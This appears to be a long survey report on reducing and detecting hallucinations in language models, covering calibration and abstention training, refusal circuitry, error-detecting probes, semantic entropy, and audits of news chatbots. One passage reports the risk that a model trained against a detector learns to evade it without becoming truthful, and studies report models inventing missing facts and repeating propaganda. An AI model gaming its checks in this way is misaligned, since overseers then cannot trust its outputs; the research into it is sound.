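Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They trained one copy of the model with the new reward and another with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points with the new reward and 37 with the ordinary one. The new reward did not reduce the error rate, as the model answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 63.0% with the ordinary reward.

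On six other tests, which included trivia, science and maths, the model trained with the new reward was right 56.2% of the time, against 53.9% for the baseline. Its confidence gap was 21 points. The baseline's was 46, and the model's before either kind of training was 40, so ordinary reinforcement learning had made calibration worse. In a second experiment, on 15,000 maths problems, the new reward produced a gap on maths of 10 points, against the baseline's 26, with almost the same accuracy. On other subjects the gap was 25 points against 49, though accuracy was slightly lower, at 50.9% against 52.5%.

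A model can be well calibrated without helping users identify which answers to distrust. If it is right 62% of the time and states 62% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. In the HotpotQA test, a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful, but a doctor checking drug doses would want much better.

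The squared gap is also a weak signal when confidence is near 100%. A model that states 99.98% confidence but is right 99.9% of the time loses less than a millionth of a point, yet it would need to learn the difference between those two figures to keep errors below one in 5,000 claims.

### A threshold set by the user

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a model to decide whether to answer based on the error penalty stated in the question, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. They put a random confidence threshold in each prompt and set the penalty to match. The threshold had little effect on their model, Qwen3 4B, which declined to answer too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

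Having the model state its confidence and applying the threshold afterwards gave better results. After training on maths, the model solved 39.5% of BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, compared with 36.1% when trained with an ordinary reward. With the threshold at 50% confidence, it either answered correctly or declined a problem it would have got wrong in 78% of cases, compared with 39% with the ordinary reward and 72% for GPT-5, which solved far more of the problems.

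The skill carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the same model answered 5.8% of questions correctly, and its confidence was off by about 46 points, down from 82 before training. It therefore stated roughly 50% confidence on average, though nearly all its answers were wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was off by a similar amount, but that is a low standard, since GPT-5's was off by only 10 points.

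Almost a year later, He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, explained why the model had ignored the threshold. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose four of eight attempts are wrong and four are abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the wrong answers are 0.5 below the average, and the standard deviation is 0.5. With a penalty of 9, they are 4.5 below, and the standard deviation is 4.5. After the division, a wrong answer counts as −1 and an abstention as +1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect.

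They removed the division, but then the penalty grew without limit as the threshold approached 100%, so a few questions with high thresholds could dominate the training. To prevent this, they gradually scaled down all the rewards for high thresholds as training went on. Multiplying the three rewards by the same positive number doesn't change whether answering is the better choice.

Zefeng He and his colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 15,000 maths problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested them on eight benchmarks. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the smaller model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Wrong answers therefore fell from roughly 26% of all questions to 10%, and right answers fell from 55% to 41%. When told that guessing carried no penalty, both models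 did about as well as models trained with an ordinary reward.

The smaller model still missed the 90% target by nine points, and obscure facts were much harder than maths. On a version of SimpleQA, the accuracy of the larger model's answers fell short of the target by 37 points on average, the same as with ordinary training. It declined more questions but doesn't seem to have become better at choosing which ones. On AIME, a maths competition, it met the targets, while ordinary training fell 22 points short. A model may notice a contradiction or an unproved step while solving a problem, but there may be no comparable clue when it recalls a birthday.

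### Does training for reasoning make abstention worse?

Some questions are impossible for any model to answer. For example, a model can't say how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions of this kind from 20 datasets. Some left out necessary information, while others rested on a false premise or had no known answer. A model could abstain by saying "I don't know", pointing out the problem, or answering only in part.

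Larger models were hardly better than small ones at abstaining, and training for reasoning made models worse at it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on maths problems from which the researchers had deleted necessary information. Longer reasoning made one model more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their working but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information.

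The benchmark's models date mostly from 2024 and early 2025, but later tests found similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models abstained less well than people, and traced the gap to reasoning training by comparing them with versions of the same models without that training. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models on instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher levels of reasoning. The six models in the main comparison abstained on 9% to 39% of the instructions, mostly when the object mentioned didn't exist and rarely when the instruction was ambiguous.

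*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026), the most recent study, gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science and allowed them to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one, abstention rose by only 1.5 to 11.1 points. This may be partly because a model that couldn't answer the original question also couldn't detect that the right answer was missing. Even so, the models differed far more in how often they abstained than in how well they detected when they should.

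The harm seems to come more from the reward than from reasoning. Damani and colleagues' models also reasoned before answering, and their calibration improved. It was best when they wrote out their doubts before saying how confident they were. In Wu and colleagues' SimpleQA test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence was off by 20 points with extended reasoning and 32 without. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, made models abstain more often without declining many more answerable questions.

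### The cost of saying "I don't know"

The main objection to training models this way is commercial. A model that declines half of its users' questions isn't very useful, and they may switch to one that guesses. Users notice a refusal immediately but discover a wrong answer only if they check it, so a model that guesses can seem better than it is. In the Llama experiment with documents, the model trained with the ordinary reward gave 52 right answers per hundred questions, and the one trained with the three-valued reward gave 44. A user who never checks would see 100 answers from the first model and 63 from the second.

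There seem to be no public figures on how many users a company loses when its model declines to answer. The number probably depends on what people use the model for. A law firm that has been penalized for citing an invented case will tolerate more refusals than someone looking up trivia.

Stating confidence avoids refusals altogether. Damani and colleagues' model answered every question and lost almost no accuracy on the subject it had trained on. But users then have to decide how to act on the stated confidence, and an average gap of 21 points makes it too unreliable on subjects unfamiliar to the model.

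Partial answers are often more useful than a guess or a refusal. An assistant could tell the dog's owner to multiply the weight in kilograms by 5 mg, and ask what the dog weighs. *EARS* (2026) describes Abstain-R1, a method that rewards a model for abstaining and for asking a suitable follow-up question. Wu and colleagues had their model mark doubtful steps in a complete solution. They trained it only on whether the final answer was right, and set its overall confidence equal to that of its least certain step, so it could state low overall confidence only by marking at least one step as doubtful. After training, the model gave a correct step higher confidence than an incorrect one about 79% of the time, up from 62%.

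If users can choose the threshold, a company can sell the same model to a law firm that needs few wrong answers and a pub that doesn't mind guesses. Mild thresholds also lose few right answers. In Zefeng He and colleagues' AIME test, raising a low target removed many wrong answers but hardly changed the number of right ones. Most people never change a default setting, though, so the company would still have to decide how much the model guesses by default.

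### What companies say about their own models

No laboratory seems to have said publicly that it used one of these rewards on factual questions to train a released model. Researchers at Meta, ByteDance and several universities ran the main experiments, on open models much smaller than the leading ones.

Some companies use similar scores for testing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations, lists right answers minus wrong ones as the key measure for factual questions, which matches the three-valued reward. Testing with this score doesn't guarantee a more cautious model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5, gives more right and more wrong answers, and has a slightly lower net score.

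Google's Gemini 4 Carbon declines to answer far more often than Gemini 3 Pro did. Either a reward for abstaining or training on examples of good refusals could produce such a change.

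## Experiments that detect errors inside and after the model

Training a model to decline questions it can't answer works only if something inside the model distinguishes those questions from the ones it can answer. Researchers have found such a signal in models' internal activity. It is a fairly good indicator of whether a model recognises a name, but a less reliable one of whether its answer is true. Detectors that use the signal catch many invented facts but miss many errors that a model makes every time it is asked the same question.

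### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, answers or declines a question (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal steps using 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. They then tracked which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced its response.

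When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it has no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produces this reply. Features that respond to any user's message switch the group on, so the model declines by default. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the group, and the model replies "Basketball".

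The team tested this explanation by altering the features. When they strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes expressed doubt.

A name can be familiar to a model that lacks the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the features for known names and answers, which inhibited the refusal, and the model gave a plausible title. When the team suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this kind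 of error a "misfire".

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from that quarter. They also had to change the features far more than ordinary prompts do, and strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The pathway is probably only part of the mechanism.

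Similar features exist in models from other companies. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features responded almost exclusively to one group. The feature for unknown names responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", which resemble the titles of a real film and a real song.

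Strengthening that feature made the smallest Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions, and it even declined to give LeBron James's birthplace. Removing the feature made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained model, before any training to decline questions. Pretraining therefore already leads the model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and later training can connect that distinction to a refusal. This makes Kurzweil's remedy more feasible, because developers don't have to create self-knowledge from nothing.

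But to avoid the Karpathy error, a model needs a more specific signal that indicates whether it can recall a particular fact about a familiar person. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports that such a signal appears in models before they produce the answer.

### Probes that flag invented names

At each layer of its network, a language model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, h. A probe is a simple classifier that reads this list and estimates the risk of an error:

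risk = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. This simplicity is useful because a weighted sum can't do much processing itself. If it can pick out errors, the information needed to do so must already be present in the model's activity, as *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) points out.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They had several open models write long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name or date and labelled it as supported or not. Training adjusted the probes' weights until unsupported items tended to get high scores. Once trained, the probes need no search and add almost no computation to generating an answer.

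AUROC, the usual measure of a detector, is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct item. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe scored 87%, and a version that also adjusted the model slightly scored 90%. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine items, the second version caught 72% of the invented items in long answers and 95% in short trivia answers.

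The probes also detected wrong answers to maths problems, though they had not been trained on maths. But they detect invented items, so they can miss a false connection between two real ones. The Karpathy error is an example, because both the man and the paper exist.

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop the model and have it say "I don't know" whenever the risk passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, substantially reducing errors also meant losing about half of the right answers, which they considered impractical. Training models to abstain involves a similar trade-off, but the loss here seems larger. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) describes a probe that acts before the model writes anything, estimating from the question alone how likely the model is to answer wrongly.

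A model can also correct flagged claims. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the company Goodfire used probes to find doubtful claims in long answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B. They then trained the model to keep, retract or correct each one, using other probes to score its corrections. The complete system, which generated 32 possible corrections and picked the best, reduced hallucinations by 58%.

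Repairing false claims directly accounted for 13 of the 58 percentage points in that reduction. Another 10 came from the training, which made the model hallucinate less even without corrections. The other 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing its answer, after which it made fewer errors in the rest of the text. The probes caught 56% of the false claims, and the model mishandled 42% of those they caught.

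A model trained with a detector as its reward might learn to avoid detection without becoming more truthful. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which the training couldn't change, and found no sign of evasion. They warn that longer training might produce it.

Probes require access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders are mostly limited to using them on models with public weights, as *CrossHallu* (2026) notes. The developer of a closed model can build probes for it.

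### Comparing several answers

Semantic entropy can detect errors without access to the inside of a model. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues designed it for errors that vary from one attempt to the next (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024). For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

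The method asks the model the same question several times, usually ten. A language model then compares the answers and groups those that imply each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. If a share p of the answers falls into each group, the semantic entropy is

−Σ p log p

summed over the groups. It is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups.

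*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a model with half a billion parameters that answered the same multiple-choice question five times with D, A, B, D and C. The correct answer was B. The answers' shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give an entropy of 1.92 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four options. But when the model answered "D", it gave that letter a probability of almost 100%, so checking that probability alone would not have revealed any uncertainty.

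Semantic entropy scored an average AUROC of 79% across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 69% for measuring variation without grouping answers by meaning. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and compared the model's new answers with the original claim. These methods multiply the computation needed for each reply.

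### Errors a model makes every time

Comparing answers can't reveal an error that appears in all of them. Sebastian Farquhar acknowledged this when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the method, and added that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the problem on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further answers all meant the same as the first. As models grew larger, errors that varied became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 82% to 92% on the varying errors but only 36% to 54% on the self-consistent ones, often worse than chance. A self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, so right answers that vary a little look riskier.

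Newer models seem to have the same weakness. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on four models and seven sets of questions, many of them financial. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored only 48% to 62%. Across the tests, all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of wrong answers, depending on the question set.

Some of this failure may come from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which can be high for two sentences that differ only in a number. On GPT-5.4's answers about financial texts, a version that measured degrees of similarity without forming groups scored 75%, against 49% for the standard version, so the answers must have differed in ways that the grouping hid. No method was best in every test, and the question sets were small, with 30 to 200 questions each.

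When all of a model's sampled answers agree, the probabilities it assigns to each piece of text can still help detect errors, but a model can be confident and wrong. In Pawar and colleagues' tests, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers on which all samples agreed showed less uncertainty by this measure than a typical right answer.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) also reports that a refusal can look as certain as a correct fact, so a detector based on the model's certainty becomes less useful as models learn to decline to answer. Such a detector also fails on citations, which have to be looked up.

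Probes do better on self-consistent errors, but still not well. When Tan and colleagues tested probes on a different topic from the one they were trained on, the probes scored 69% to 79%. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They asked models to complete sentences about people and places, then blocked the flow of information from the name of the person or place to the answer. If this changed the model's prediction a lot, the answer depended on something the model associated with the name.

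Some wrong answers depended on the name as strongly as right ones did. One example is "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", where the name and the city often occur together in the training text. Such answers made up 16% of all errors by Llama 3 8B. Detectors that read the model's internal activity scored 48% to 69% on them, compared with 86% to 93% on errors without such an association. After being trained to decline, the model declined in 33% of cases with the association and 82% of cases without it.

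So the internal signal mainly shows whether the model is recalling something, and a false association can look the same as a fact. This is a bigger problem for the subjects people ask about most. False associations caused nearly 30% of errors on the most popular subjects in Cheang and colleagues' data, compared with about 1% on the least popular. The models were small, and a larger one may have learned enough other facts about Obama to avoid the mistake.

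*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that performance depended on both the task and the model, so a detector's results on one test are a poor guide to its results on another. Access to the model's internal activity raised the best scores but didn't guarantee an improvement.

### What a detector does to 1,000 claims

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false, and a detector catches 80% of the false claims but wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. That detector would perform slightly better than Obeso and colleagues' best result on long answers.

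| | False | True | Total | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 | 30% |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 | 1.2% |

If the system deletes every flagged claim, it removes 40 false ones and 95 true ones. The share of false claims in the remaining text falls from 5% to about 1.2%, which is still about 58 times the rate of one in 5,000. To reach that rate with the same number of false alarms, the detector would have to catch 99.7% of the false claims.

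When a model is more accurate, a larger share of the detector's warnings are false alarms. If only 10 claims in 10,000 are false, the same detector catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 999 true ones. About one unflagged claim in 4,500 is then false, which nearly meets the standard. But users would see about 125 false alarms for every error caught, and most would soon ignore the warnings. The detector would probably also catch fewer than 80% of the errors, because those that remain in a better model are more likely to be self-consistent.

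A system could send only the 135 flagged claims in the first example to a slower, more expensive checker instead of deleting them. The checker used in HalluHard, for example, is right about 88% of the time. If its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, the final text would lose only 11 true claims, and about 1.6% of the remaining claims would be false.

### A second model as the checker

A second model can help detect errors because different models tend to make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error in Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. The team had a second model read the first model's answers and trained a probe on the second model's internal activity. Combining this probe with the original one raised AUROC on self-consistent errors in an unfamiliar subject from 69–79% to 79–88%.

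A model checking another model's answers will approve a mistake that it also makes. Two models trained on much the same text may share popular misconceptions, and two from the same company may have more mistakes in common.

A checker that can search the web depends less on memory. Obeso and colleagues used one, Claude 4 Sonnet with web search, to label their training data, and tested it by planting 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. On the 1,000 claims above, about 1.2% of the claims it left unflagged would be false, the same as for the imaginary detector, but it would raise about 150 false alarms instead of 95. Newer models may well do better, but this checker's judgments clearly still needed checking, even with web search.

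A model that searches the web is also much more expensive than a probe. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 scoring corrections with probes during the main part of their training, and estimated that Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost about $344,000. But they needed a searching model to label the examples the probes learned from, so the probes repeat some of that model's mistakes.

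### Where a checker can reject every invalid step

In mathematics, a computer can check an argument without judging how plausible it is. A person or model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker, such as Lean, tests whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, and their sum as 2(m + n), which is even. If it writes the sum as 2mn instead, the checker rejects the step, even if the surrounding text is convincing.

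A proof checker makes even a very unreliable model useful. If the model has a 1% chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts give it a 99% chance of finding at least one. The checker discards the failures, so the user sees either a valid proof or none. A person still has to check that the formal theorem matches what they meant, because a correct proof of the wrong statement will also pass.

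Prasad and colleagues distinguish open-ended tasks, such as writing a factual report, from mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check answers. Even in programming, the usual tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

To check most factual claims, such as a birthday, a program has to find a record and trust it, because the claims don't follow from axioms. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, note that checking claims against references requires a suitable collection of texts, which rules out most open-ended advice, reasoning and forecasting. A few subjects, such as the chemical elements, have a complete official list, and there a lookup can be almost as strict as a proof checker. Elsewhere a missing record doesn't show that a claim is false, sources disagree, and a statement such as "the drug is usually well tolerated"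 depends on what counts as "usually". If a model makes 500 guesses at a birthday that nobody recorded, one may well be right, but no program can identify it.

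## Audits of assistants in everyday use

In an audit, outsiders put realistic questions to the assistants the public uses, and people usually judge the answers because no program can check most factual claims. This tests the whole product, including the pages its search finds, and it can cover facts that changed as recently as the week before. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found far more errors than benchmarks that ask short questions and allow search. In many cases, the assistant had accurately reported an outdated or false page rather than invented something. A model that knows more or guesses less can still make this kind of error.

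### News questions in 14 languages

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organisers based the questions on what audiences search for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and did not consider their difficulty. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers, plus some to local questions, without knowing which assistant had written them.

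The journalists called a problem with accuracy "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader, and applied similar standards to sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. By these standards, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. These are the shares for each assistant, calculated from the published counts:

| Significant problems with | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
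|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Quotations (where the answer had any) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Anything | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |

Gemini performed worst overall by a wide margin but had the smallest share of significant factual errors. Its main fault was giving no link, or a link that didn't support what it had written. If false quotations also count as inaccuracies, the rates for all four assistants fall between 18% and 22%. So the figure most relevant to Kurzweil's prediction is about 20%, less than half the headline figure.

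The sourcing figures may also be less typical of ordinary use. Each question began with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible". Few users would write this, and it may have led assistants to credit a broadcaster with claims from elsewhere. However, broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test, which should have improved the answers.

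Broadcasters have an interest in the result, since assistants draw readers away from their sites. Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison fairer, but a journalist could still be too strict with all four. Project teams rechecked every significant problem the journalists reported, but the description of the method gives no figure for how often two journalists would have rated the same answer the same way.

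### Inventions, old facts and bad sources

The study's examples include four faults that need different remedies:

| Fault | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Perplexity supplied two quotations about a strike by Birmingham refuse collectors that the BBC couldn't find anywhere | Decline to quote, or compare each quotation with the source |
| Outdated information | ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis as the current Pope more than a month after he died | Search for recent pages and compare their dates |
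| Poor sourcing | Gemini credited a claim to Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* | Check that each link supports the claim |
| Repetition of an unsuitable or false source | Gemini used a satirical radio sketch as evidence in a serious answer about Elon Musk | Choose better sources |

The EBU and BBC did not publish separate rates for the four, but they describe outdated information as one of the most common problems. In one answer, Copilot gave the date of Pope Francis's death and still called him the current Pope. In another, it wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

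A detector of faithfulness errors would not flag the vaccine answer, because the BBC article does support it. Training the model to abstain when uncertain might not help either, since a BBC article is good grounds for confidence. Search comes closest to a fix among Kurzweil's remedies, but this error came from a search.

Assistants also misrepresented sources that were current and correct. When asked about tariffs, Gemini answered that the United States had imposed them on "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.

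Assistants had the most trouble with stories that changed quickly. Among answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, 47% had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The reported death toll changed almost every day for a while, so an assistant that combined several reports could easily give a wrong total.

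### Whether news answers have improved

The BBC had run a similar test on the same four assistants in December 2024. In its own results six months later, the share of answers with any significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems had fallen from 31% to 25%. The first round covered 362 answers and the second 237. With samples of that size, the overall fall is too large to attribute to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems could be due to chance.

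ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, and its accuracy did not improve. Gemini had moved to a newer model, and its share of answers with significant inaccuracies fell from 46% to 25%. This is some evidence that better models make fewer errors in news answers, but the rounds also differed in other ways. The second round used free versions of three assistants that the BBC had previously tested in paid versions, which probably raised the error rate. It also had fewer questions about developing stories, which probably lowered the rate.

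The EBU's 2025 audit does not seem to have been repeated in 2026. In July the EBU was still citing its 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The same article reports that 10% of people in an international survey now use chatbots for news.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six chatbots over 14 days in February. They used 2,100 factual questions based on same-day reporting from six BBC regional services, including Hindi, Arabic and Turkish. The best scored between 93.7% and 95.6% on multiple-choice questions, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), though some of the stories were only hours old. Scores were lower in Hindi.

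Accuracy fell by 11–13% when the chatbots had to write the answer themselves instead of choosing from a list, which leaves the best of them right a little over 80% of the time. Multiple choice is easier because the model only has to recognise the correct answer, but real users don't supply a list of options. Users also get details wrong, and accuracy dropped sharply when a question contained a slightly false premise.

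The results of a second audit from 2026 look much worse. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes how experts judged 12,542 answers that four chatbots gave to 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, healthcare and other subjects. It reports that an answer about the American midterm elections had a 90% chance of containing a material flaw.

That 90% includes partisan lean and citations to state-controlled media. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports factual errors in nearly 36% of election answers. Across all subjects, error rates were higher for breaking news (44%) than for prompts on lasting topics (26%), according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*.

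These rates are for whole answers. If a typical election answer contains 20 claims and errors are independent, a 36% chance of at least one error means about 2.2% of claims are wrong. Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, hoped the study would push companies to give news the same priority as maths and coding, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). In response, Anthropic asked to see the underlying data.

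### False claims and the end of refusals

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. In August 2025, the chatbots repeated these claims about 35% of the time (Euronews, 2025). NewsGuard reported in a headline that the rate had nearly doubled in a year, which implies a rate of roughly 18% in August 2024.

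Over the same year, the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes the change to live web search, which gave the chatbots something to say about recent events. Treating every other response as a correction of the false claim, the figures per 100 questions are:

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the claim | 51 | 65 |
| Repeated the claim | 18 | 35 |
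| Declined | 31 | 0 |

The shares of right and false answers both rose. If nothing else changed, the chatbots answered 31 more questions, correcting the claim in 14 cases and repeating it in 17. Under ordinary exam grading, which doesn't penalize false answers, their score rose from 51 to 65. With a penalty of 1 point for each false answer, it fell from 33 to 30, and with a penalty of 3 points, it fell from −3 to −40.

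Chatbots had become better at finding web pages than at judging them. In the August 2025 test, six chatbots repeated one false claim as fact, and several cited sites in the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Such propaganda can appear in search results before any reliable outlet has written about the claim. The chatbot's answer then matches its source, so the fix has to be choosing better sources. Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* supports this. In that study, models with web search and advanced reasoning still checked facts poorly, and giving them carefully chosen evidence helped more than using a smarter model.

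NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a lower rate, just over 28%, for the 11 chatbots tested in January 2026. This isn't good evidence of improvement, because each test uses only ten false claims. If every chatbot failed on one claim in one test and none failed on it in the next, the average would fall by ten percentage points. The products also change quickly. NewsGuard's May 2026 audit lists ChatGPT-5.2, although OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default that month.

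A later test was more favourable to chatbots. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on false narratives from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot caught the falsehood.

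Most audits don't compare chatbots with what people would otherwise use. A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time would still be an improvement on a search page that misleads people more often. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates that about one in eight voters consulted chatbots around a general election, and finds little evidence that doing so made people less informed. Chatbots still give wrong answers, but people may check what they read or ask mostly questions that chatbots answer correctly.

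### The same question every day

Most audits test each question only once. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, instead put the same questions to leading assistants every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its first report on the project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of models as five.

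Full Fact's staff wrote a model answer to each question and marked the responses by hand against five criteria. *Factuality* covers whether the claims are accurate. *Transparency* covers whether the assistant admits uncertainty and cites good sources. *Timeliness* covers whether it gives current information and recognises when its knowledge may be out of date. *Consistency* covers whether it gives materially the same answer over time and when the user rewords the question. *Civic responsibility* covers balance on questions that matter to democracy.

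The assistants answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But they repeatedly presented old information as current, including policies and figures that had since changed. Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For example, an answer about prescription charges that is right for England is wrong for Wales, where prescriptions are free. An assistant can avoid that mistake by asking where the user lives.

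An assistant could be wrong one day and right the next, though Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model "abandoned a coherent answer altogether". A single check can easily miss rare errors. If an assistant has a 1% chance of getting a question wrong each day, it has about an even chance of giving at least one wrong answer in 70 days (1 − 0.99^70 ≈ 51%), but an auditor who asks once has a 99% chance of getting a right answer.

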